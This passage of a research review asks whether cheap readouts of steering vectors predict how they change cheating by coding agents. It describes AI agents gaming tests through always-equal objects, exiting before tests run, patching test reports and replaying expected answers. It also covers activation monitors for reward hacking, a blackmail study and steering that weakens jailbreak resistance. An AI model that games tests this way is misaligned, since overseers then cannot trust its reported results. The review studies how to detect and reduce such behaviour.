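| Trained, added | Bare digits | 0% | 88–95% | 72–82% |
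| Trained, capped | "effected", "chiefly" | 0–3% | 75–83% | 63–70% |
| Rules in the prompt, no steering | | 2% | 78% | 77% |

The trained vector did at least as well as the other two, even though the words associated with it were uninformative. At a strength of 16, it eliminated cheating and raised honest submissions to 92%. The agent solved 82% of the original problems, up from 75%. That gain is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that the vector made the agent worse at solving them.

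The rule-citation vector has the most explicit word list of all. Adding the vector cut cheating to 3%, but applying it with a floor left cheating at 10–22%. The word list is the same in both cases, so it cannot predict the difference.

A rule in the prompt did about as well as most of the vectors. But most of the rule's benefit disappeared when the researchers added one sentence telling the agent to ignore any rule that stopped it from passing the tests. They did not test the vectors with that sentence added.

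### What the trained vector supports

The trained vector is good evidence that a large shift in likelihood, measured when an agent was about to commit to a cheat, predicted the direction of the change in cheating. Meek and colleagues trained the vector only to shift the likelihoods of fixed sentences, and cheating then fell from about 16 of 60 runs to none.

The likelihoods came from agent transcripts, which is close to the theory section's suggestion of measuring at saved decision points, although the training texts left out most of the earlier history. The result is therefore little evidence that likelihoods measured with an ordinary chat question, such as "Do you edit the test or report the conflict?", would predict agent behaviour.

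The experiment also doesn't show that likelihoods can rank vectors. Meek and colleagues don't report how far the average-based or rule-citation vectors shifted the same sentences, so those shifts can't be compared with the cheating rates. The cheating rates are also hard to rank, because eight of the 20 steered conditions had no cheating, and zero in 60 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

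Even the direction of the change was easy to guess, because the researchers designed every vector to reduce cheating, and cheating fell in all 20 conditions. They also tested no random vectors. Solve rates held steady, so the vectors probably did not reduce cheating simply by damaging the model. But the random vector that improved GPT-OSS shows that good task performance does not rule out a non-specific effect. These results also cover only one model and one kind of task.

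Subtracting the average-based cheating vector also pushes the agent toward finishing, because sentences that decline to cheat usually come just before the model submits its work. Meek and colleagues confirmed this by building a separate direction for being about to act, which overlaps with the declining end of their vector. When they removed that component, the leading words at the cheating end were still "disguised" and "trick". Part of the fall in cheating may therefore come from agents submitting sooner, a competing outcome that does not show up in a list of cheating words.

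### The same vectors on short replies

Tests on short replies alone would have made the average-based vector look much weaker than it was in the agent. Meek and colleagues tested their vectors on 309 one-turn prompts from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset in which the user states how the answer will be scored and the model can game the score, for example by stuffing the text with keywords. Subtracting the average-based vector at a strength of 24 reduced gaming from 42% to 28%. In the agent, a strength of 2 cut cheating from 27% to 3%.

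The model also wrote short stories in which someone faces an awkward question. Subtracting the vector at a strength of 16 only reduced the share of characters who lied from 33% to 27%, while adding it at the same strength raised the share to 56%. A weaker effect is not surprising, because the vector came from coding transcripts and these behaviours differ from cheating on code. But a developer who screened vectors on short replies might have rejected one that worked very well in the agent.

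The trained vector's effect depended on the sentences used to train it. The version trained on promises to submit honest work left gaming at 23% on the one-turn prompts. There is nothing to submit in these prompts, so the researchers trained another version on shorter sentences that only reject cheating. This version reduced gaming to 12% at a similar strength and to 6% at a higher strength. At the higher strength, 11% of the answers were empty, cut off or repetitive, compared with 4% without steering. Set answers seem to work best when the model could naturally write them in the setting of interest.

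### A high hacking score with little hacking

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, tested how a reward-hacking score computed from a model's activations changes when the model moves from writing text to acting as an agent. They fine-tuned several models on harmless examples, on School of Reward Hacks, or on mixtures of the two. A classifier scored each token from 0 to 1 by how closely the activations resembled those of the model trained only on School of Reward Hacks.

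The agents then worked on household tasks in a text-based simulation. The researchers had added ways to game the reward, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that the task was complete. These are the results for Qwen, the model with the most complete data:

| Fine-tuning data | Mean hacking score | Steps that gamed the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| Mix05 (least reward hacking) | 0.816 | 0.7% |
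| Mix10 | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| Mix50 | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| Reward hacking only | 0.966 | 1.9% |

The model with the highest score gamed the reward in fewer than 2% of its steps, while Mix50, with a lower score, did so in 45%. Across the five models, the rank correlation between the score and the rate of gaming is 0.2. Wilhelm and Kao interpret the score as a sign of a hidden tendency that a model acts on only when it has the opportunity. That may be right in general, but it does not explain why Mix50 gamed the reward so much more often, since all five models had the same options.

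The score was more useful for individual steps. It predicted with an AUROC of 0.77 whether the next action would game the reward, and flagging the riskiest fifth of steps caught 68% of these actions. For a broader category of bad actions, the AUROC was only 0.57, but it rose to 0.67 when the researchers added the model's uncertainty about its next token and information about the situation.

Subtracting a reward-hacking direction at every token reduced the reward that agents gained without completing the task. That reward fell by 0.8 points for Mix05, 2.0 for Mix10 and 2.2 for Mix50. These are selected results, and steering only when the score was high worked less consistently. The paper reports neither task success under steering nor a random-direction control, so some of the reduction could come from agents doing less.

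### When honest work falls too

*Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California San Diego, shows how large that drawback can be. It tests a coding model on 103 *ImpossibleBench* tasks while subtracting a cheating direction, computed as a difference of averages, either only while the model reads the prompt or throughout.

| Steering | Cheated | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
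| None | 7.8% | 23.3% |
| While reading the prompt | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| Throughout | 1.0% | 13.5% |

Assuming one run per task, steering throughout reduced cheating from eight tasks to one, but it also reduced honest solutions from 24 to 14, so it is hard to say how much of the change is specific to cheating. With prompt-only steering, cheating fell from eight tasks to about four, which could be chance given how few cases there were.

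On the tasks where the model was most inclined to cheat, prompt-only steering eliminated cheating, and the rate of honest solutions was 31.3%. With steering throughout, the cheating rate was 6.3% and the rate of honest solutions was 50%. These percentages would fit a set of only 16 tasks, in which case the difference in cheating is a single task.

The thesis concludes that the model mostly commits to cheating while it reads the prompt. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, an ICML 2026 paper, also suggests this, since steering on the prompt gave a better combination of cheating rate and accuracy than steering on the response. Like Yap's experiment, these findings would favour measuring the likelihood at the end of the prompt. But the task-badness results suggest that the pressure to cheat builds up over many failed attempts, which a measurement before the first attempt would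 miss. Both accounts may be right if the agent's reading of each new test result matters as much as its reading of the original task.

### Steering by a predicted hacking score

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, calculate at each token which change would most reduce a predicted hacking score, whereas a fixed vector pushes in the same direction at every token. They trained a small network to produce the score from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B as it read synthetic examples of cheating and honest work. The model hardly ever cheated at that stage. They then applied the network, unchanged, to a later version that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning.

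When the score at a token exceeds 0.5, the method takes three small steps down its gradient:

$$h^{(j+1)} = h^{(j)} + \frac{\alpha\,\bar{h}}{3}\,\frac{\nabla q(h^{(j)})}{\lVert \nabla q(h^{(j)}) \rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the score before conversion to a value between 0 and 1, $\bar{h}$ is the typical length of the activations, and $\alpha$ is negative to reduce hacking. The method recalculates the gradient after each step. At $\alpha = -1$, the total change can be as long as a typical activation. This is four times the strength used against task badness (−0.25), but the change affects only the tokens that the network flags.

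On 64 programming problems with one response each, steering at $\alpha = -1$ reduced detected cheating from 24 responses to none. The model kept all 12 of its honest passes and gained two more, although more responses ended without an answer. A judge that was not told which responses had been steered found only two minor disruptions in the reasoning.

The researchers compared this with steering along a linear classifier's direction, again only at flagged tokens. Their own network detected cheating better, but at $\alpha = -1$ both methods eliminated cheating and left the same number of honest passes. Their method preserved more correct answers only at stronger settings. At those settings, steering along the difference of averages often left the model without an answer.

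These were single responses, not agent runs, so the model never retried after seeing a test fail. The method also lowers the score directly, so a low score afterwards is no evidence of honest behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu therefore checked the final answers separately, using fixed rules and a language model.

The synthetic examples covered three exploits: an object that compares equal to anything, a command that ends the program before the tests run, and a patch that changes the test report. All three disappeared from the steered answers. But at $\alpha = -2$, one solution ignored its input, counted how many times the tests had called it, and returned the expected answers in order. It passed the tests and the rules counted it as an honest success, so the separate check was needed to catch it.

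## Criteria for extending an interpretability claim to agents

A vector that raises the probability of bare digits can eliminate cheating, and suppressing a feature labelled "deception" can leave lying unchanged. So a sensible list of promoted words is weak evidence about how an agent will behave. How much more evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim, and people often use the sentence "the model has a cheating direction" to make three different claims.

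### Three claims about one direction

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The direction represents cheating | A classifier can tell from unsteered activations whether the model is planning to cheat |
| The direction causes cheating in the tested setting | Adding the vector changes the answers to test questions, and random vectors of equal length do not |
| The direction can control cheating in agents | Adding the vector changes what agents do, on tasks that played no part in building it |

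Evidence for one claim may provide little support for the others. In the blackmail study on Gemma 3 12B, a classifier could decode the decision from the activations, but steering along the classifier's direction did not clearly change the blackmail rate. The vector that Meek and colleagues trained on fixed sentences stopped agents from cheating, but nobody has shown that it represents anything specific.

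*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by the evidence they need, using a three-level scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Finding that activations differ between refused and accepted requests establishes an association. Changing the activations and seeing refusals change establishes the effect of an intervention under the conditions tested. The hardest claims are counterfactual, such as which change would have made the model refuse a particular request that it accepted.

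Joshi and colleagues call a working steering vector a "control handle". Researchers can use it to shift a behaviour, but it may mix several concepts, and the model may not rely on it in its own computations.

The claim that an intervention can control an agent is about the intervention's effect in a new setting, so it isn't a counterfactual claim. Causal inference has a separate theory, transportability, about when an effect measured in one population holds in another. Joshi and colleagues say it is still an open research question whether this theory could predict where a change to a model will generalise.

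In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them. Readers could interpret about half of the claims as stronger than the evidence supports, and one common pattern was generalising from a single set of prompts. Joshi and colleagues attribute this mismatch more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) proposes that authors list the assumptions behind a causal claim, because the validation scores they usually report don't test those assumptions. The rule covers only papers that use causal language, so an author could avoid it by calling a direction "associated with" cheating. Readers might still expect intervening on that direction to change agents' behaviour.

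*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges methods by whether their results are falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict future failures. It rates four families of methods, including sparse autoencoders and classifiers trained on activations, and none meets all three standards.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends repeating a method with several random seeds to separate stable findings from fragile ones. It also scores how necessary a component is for a behaviour, where $M$ is the average measure of that behaviour:

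$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{component removed}}}{M_{\text{intact}}}$$

If removing a component cut cheating from 40% of runs to 10%, the score would be 0.75. A change that left the agent unable to do anything would get the maximum score of 1, so for agents the score is useful only alongside a check that the agent still works.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends, more generally, treating a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses to test. The paper is mainly about researchers who treat a model's mechanisms as evidence about the outside world, but the advice also applies to claims about agents.

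### Proxy tasks

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) put less weight on explaining mechanisms. They recommend choosing a long-term safety goal and then a proxy task, a smaller problem whose measurable results track progress toward the goal. One of their examples is predicting which prompt changes will stop an unwanted behaviour. On this view, a vector that passes a well-chosen test is valuable even if nobody can explain it.

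Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which broadly supports the pragmatic approach, warns that the more researchers optimise for a proxy, the more likely the proxy is to drift from the goal.

Both objections apply to readouts that are easy to compute. If a researcher searches thousands of vectors for the one that most reduces the probability of "edit the test", the chosen vector may change that phrase's probability and little else. But neither objection provides a way to measure how good a proxy is. Medical statisticians have worked on that problem for decades, because finding out whether a treatment saves lives can take years.

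### When a substitute measurement misleads

After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so there was reason to hope that drugs that suppress the extra beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo, only in patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. The drugs reduced the extra beats, the substitute measurement for the risk of death, but more than doubled the death rate. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991).

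Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) point out in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* that US regulators had approved both drugs because of their effect on heart rhythm. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors later applied the trial's result to patients with heart conditions that the trial had not covered. A failure in one setting may not carry over to another either.

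For steering, the extra heartbeats correspond to a cheap readout, the deaths to the run outcome and the drug to the vector. Let $Z$ be the treatment, $S$ the substitute measurement and $T$ the true outcome. Under a definition that the statistician Prentice proposed in 1989, $S$ is a valid substitute if the treatment affects $S$ exactly when it affects $T$:

$$f(S \mid Z) = f(S) \iff f(T \mid Z) = f(T)$$

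Here $f$ stands for a probability distribution. Buyse and colleagues list four conditions for checking this:

1. The treatment affects $S$.
2. The treatment affects $T$.
3. $S$ is related to $T$.
4. Among cases with the same $S$, the treatment makes no further difference to $T$, or $f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. For example, a vector that makes an agent more persistent fails it if it changes how often the agent cheats but not how likely the agent is to write "edit the test".

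This condition is also hard to establish, because it requires showing that there is no difference, and a small study may miss a difference that exists. Even meeting all four conditions doesn't prove that changing the substitute changes the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that something else may influence both.

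### Correlation across cases and across interventions

Hard tasks might make an agent cheat more and also raise a cheating score computed from its activations. The score would then predict cheating well across 200 unsteered runs. But a vector that lowers the score without making the tasks easier might have no effect on cheating. The correlation would help someone decide which runs to inspect, but not which vector to use.

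Buyse and colleagues therefore measure two correlations. In each trial $i$, they estimate the treatment's effect on the substitute, $\alpha_i$, and its effect on the true outcome, $\beta_i$. In its simpler form, the trial-level measure is the squared correlation between these effects:

$$R^2_{\text{trial}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\alpha_i, \beta_i)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\alpha_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(\beta_i)}$$

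It equals 1 if the effect on the substitute predicts the effect on the outcome exactly. The individual-level measure is the squared correlation between $S$ and $T$ across patients, after adjusting for trial and treatment. They calculated both for two diseases:

| Disease | Substitute | True outcome | Individual-level $R^2$ | Trial-level $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced ovarian cancer | Time until the cancer progresses | Survival time | 0.89 | 0.94 |
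| Age-related macular degeneration | Change in eyesight at 6 months | Change in eyesight at 12 months | 0.48 | 0.69 |

They accepted the substitute for ovarian cancer but rejected the one for eye disease, which was the same eyesight test given six months earlier. The earlier result predicted the later one too poorly to replace it. Measurements taken early in an agent's run may likewise be poor substitutes for later ones.

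A single trial can't provide the trial-level measure, because it yields only one pair of effects. Similarly, researchers who test one vector in chat and then in an agent can calculate the ratio of the two effects, but they can't tell whether it would hold for another vector. To find out, they need to measure many interventions in both settings, treating each intervention as a trial.

The parallel isn't exact. Buyse and colleagues had only four ovarian cancer trials, so they mostly used treatment centres as their units. They compared the same two treatments in every unit, whereas each vector is a different treatment. Vectors built from the same transcripts may also succeed or fail together, so eight of them may provide less evidence than eight independent trials.

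Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe three levels of evidence for a substitute. The weakest is a plausible biological explanation. An observed association between the substitute and the outcome is stronger. The strongest is randomised trials showing that treatments which improve the substitute also improve the outcome.

On this scale, a sensible word list is the weakest kind of evidence, and a classifier that predicts cheating in unsteered runs is in the middle. Cai and colleagues came closer to the strongest kind by comparing several steering methods on both first decisions and longer conversations, although they did not start from word probabilities.

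Strong evidence still applies only to the kind of treatment tested. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) cite 123 drug trials, with more than 600,000 participants, in which larger reductions in blood pressure went with larger reductions in strokes, heart failure and deaths. But they want more evidence before assuming the same for renal denervation, which lowers blood pressure by treating nerves near the kidneys. Similarly, a readout that works for difference-of-averages vectors would need to be tested again for trained vectors.

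### A worked example with eight vectors

Suppose a researcher has eight vectors meant to reduce cheating. The researcher first uses a low-compute readout to rank them by how far they shift probability from cheating words to honest ones, with 1 for the largest shift. The researcher then tests each vector in an agent and ranks them by how much they reduce cheating. The numbers in this example are invented.

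| Vector | Rank by word shift | Rank by effect in the agent | Change in cheating (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −22 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −26 |
| C | 3 | 5 | −9 |
| D | 4 | 3 | −18 |
| E | 5 | 8 | +7 |
| F | 6 | 4 | −12 |
| G | 7 | 7 | +3 |
| H | 8 | 6 | −4 |

The rank correlation depends on the difference $d$ between each vector's two ranks. Here the squared differences add up to 24:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 24}{8 \times 63} = 0.71$$

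The 95% interval for this correlation runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.94, so the true correlation could be almost perfect or almost absent. Weir and Taylor report that Germany's health technology institute, IQWiG, considers a substitute highly reliable only if the lower end of the correlation's 95% interval is at least 0.85. Even with a correlation of 0.9, a researcher would need about 14 vectors to get the lower end above 0.7, and about 86 to get it above 0.85.

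The readout predicted that all eight vectors would reduce cheating, but E and G increased it. Getting six of eight directions right is no better than guessing "less" every time. The readout did work well for drawing up a shortlist, though, because the researcher would have found the two best vectors by testing only its top two.

The agent ranks are uncertain too. With 100 runs per condition and a cheating rate near 40%, each change has a margin of error of about 14 points. The increases for E and G could both be due to chance, and so could the order of several other vectors.

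A standard formula gives the number of runs needed to distinguish two cheating rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two rates. A researcher needs about 173 runs with the vector and 173 without it to tell 40% from 55%. Halving the difference to 7.5 points raises this to nearly 690 runs per condition. Large effects need far fewer runs. About 35 per condition would be enough to distinguish 27% from 3%, the change Meek and colleagues saw with one of their vectors.

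These figures assume independent runs. Repeating one task 173 times gives a good estimate for that task, but a claim about coding tasks in general needs many different tasks.

### Nine criteria

The criteria below are this report's own proposal, and nobody has tested them as a set. They apply when someone uses an easy measurement, such as a shift in word probabilities, to support a claim about how an intervention changes agents' behaviour.

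| Criterion | Reason | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| State the models, scaffolds, tasks and strengths covered | The same kind of vector can need a higher strength in one agent and a lower one in another | The claim names all four, and the author labels anything beyond them as a prediction |
| Measure the same intervention both ways on matched items | A difference between vectors or questions can look like a difference between settings | The vector, layer, steered positions and underlying requests are the same in both settings |
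| Sweep the strength in both settings | One strength can't separate a weaker effect from a change in the half-effect dose | Each sweep has at least five strengths over a fourfold range that includes the half-effect dose |
| Include random-direction and prompting controls | Disturbance alone can reduce cheating, and a written rule may work as well as a vector | The effect is larger than that of each of 19 random vectors, and the author also reports the effect of a prompt |
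| Fix the prediction before the agent runs | A rule can fit known cases almost perfectly and fail on a new one | A dated record gives the expected direction and size, and says what would count as failure |
| Test the prediction on held-out interventions and model families | If most vectors reduce cheating, always guessing "less" looks accurate | The prediction has a smaller error than a constant guess on new vectors and on a new model family |
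| Check task success and the reading of tool results | A damaged agent may cheat less, or insist that failed tests have passed | Both stay within a margin that the researcher set in advance |
| Score actions rather than wording | An agent can cheat while its reasoning sounds calm and methodical | The score depends on files, commands and sent messages, and a person checks a sample |
| Report intervals | A few vectors or a few dozen runs can produce a striking result by chance | The conclusion still holds at the less favourable end of the 95% interval |

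Some of these thresholds are judgement calls. The requirement for 19 random vectors follows from the usual 5% standard, because a vector that is no better than random has a 1-in-20 chance of having the largest effect of the 20. With five random vectors, the chance is 1 in 6. Many of the agent experiments used one or two, or none.

The constant guess should use the same information as the prediction. For direction, it is the more common direction among the vectors used to develop the rule, and for size, it is their average effect. Manyara and colleagues recommend predicting each trial from all the others and then testing on new trials. With vectors, it is safer to leave out whole groups, such as every vector built from one dataset, because near copies of the vector being predicted would make the test too easy.

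The list overlaps with the four requirements of Pres and colleagues, who also ask for realistic tests and a baseline. Pinto's study meets more of the nine criteria than any other agent experiment described so far, but it used dummy tools, so it couldn't show whether steered agents still read tool results correctly.

### Why the check for side effects has to be broad

A steered model can pass the usual tests of ability and still have changed in ways that matter for safety. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), Siu, Crispino and colleagues applied five steering methods to three models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered toward one aim at a time, such as fewer hallucinations, and measured changes across 17 datasets. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, covers the $n$ datasets unrelated to the aim:

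$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_d \left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

Here $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$. Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling out. For changes of +3, −4, 0 and −12 points, the average is about −3, but the entanglement is 6.5.

Reasoning scores barely changed, with entanglement always below 2%. Social behaviours such as flattery changed more, as did moral and political judgements, with entanglement peaking above 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. A researcher who checked only problem-solving would have missed these larger changes. The side effects also differed between models. Steering against one type of hallucination moved political answers to the left in Gemma-2-2B and to the right in Llama-3.1-8B.

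By default, Siu and colleagues filtered out settings that greatly changed the next-token probabilities on neutral prompts. They measured this change with KL divergence, which takes little compute. Without the filter, entanglement increased in most cases and often more than doubled. A shift in word probabilities can therefore warn of side effects, even when it predicts the main effect poorly.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, looked for side effects closer to the behaviour they were steering. They tried to reduce over-refusal, in which a model rejects harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. When building the vectors, they included examples of the model refusing harmful requests, so that it would keep doing so. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a difference-of-averages vector:

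| Measure | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Answers harmless requests that sound dangerous | 84% | 92% |
| General knowledge score | 55% | 48% |
| School mathematics score | 45% | 50% |
| Safe on harmful requests | 97% | 93% |
| Safe on harmful requests with a jailbreak added | 55% | 27% |

The vector caused no statistically significant changes in general knowledge, mathematics or ordinary safety, so it would have passed the usual checks. But the share of safe responses halved under jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. Safety under jailbreaks fell for all five methods on all four models, although some of the drops were small.

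Goyal and Daumé suggest that a jailbreak makes the activations for a harmful request look more like those for a harmless one, so a vector that encourages the model to answer harmless requests also encourages it to answer disguised harmful ones.

Neither study tested agents, but the problem could be worse for them because they read web pages, emails and files written by other people, some of whom may be trying to mislead them. A check for side effects should therefore include misleading text in the kinds of sources the agent reads.

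### Cost, screening and when to run the agent

One objection is that few research groups have enough compute to meet all these criteria. If each run takes three GPU-hours and each condition needs 173 runs, comparing one steering vector with no steering takes about 1,040 GPU-hours. Testing 40 vectors against a shared baseline would take about 21,000.

Word shifts and short replies are good enough for narrowing down those 40 candidates, as long as the ones selected are then tested in agent runs. A researcher could use these readouts to choose eight, test the eight at saved decision points, and run the best three in full. The full runs would then take about 2,100 GPU-hours, roughly a tenth of what testing all 40 would take. The same readouts are also suitable for choosing layers and ruling out strengths that make the model incoherent. A mistake at this stage wastes some runs or loses a good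 candidate, but the selected vectors are still tested before anyone relies on them.

To check whether the readout is discarding good candidates, the researcher can also test a few randomly chosen rejected vectors in the agent. If they perform as well as the selected ones, the readout isn't helping.

With enough results from both settings, a researcher could replace a fixed shortlist with what Weir and Taylor call the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the substitute that reliably predicts some effect on the true outcome. For steering, this might be the smallest shift in log-odds at which the predicted range of effects on the agent contains only reductions in cheating.

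Agent runs are necessary when a developer plans to rely on a vector in a deployed agent, or when a claim specifies the size of an effect or an upper limit. For example, to claim that an agent cheats in fewer than 1% of runs, a researcher needs about 300 runs with no cheating. New runs are also necessary when the model, scaffold or kind of vector differs from those in the original test. They are necessary too when someone has optimised a vector against the readout, because earlier results from ordinary vectors may not predict its effects.

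Researchers who can't yet run agents can still publish provisional claims. In medicine, Weir and Taylor recommend that regulators use conditional approvals more often and reassess them once trials have measured the final outcome. But this follow-up can easily lapse. Weir and Taylor cite a survey of US cancer drug approvals based on substitute measurements, in which 61% had no documented correlation between the substitute and mortality. They also cite a comparison in which trials using substitutes reported effects 28% to 48% larger, on average, than trials using final outcomes.

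In their checklist, Manyara and colleagues ask authors to state how they plan to confirm their findings on the outcome that matters. For a steering vector, an author would name the agent tasks, the number of runs and the result that would lead them to withdraw the claim.
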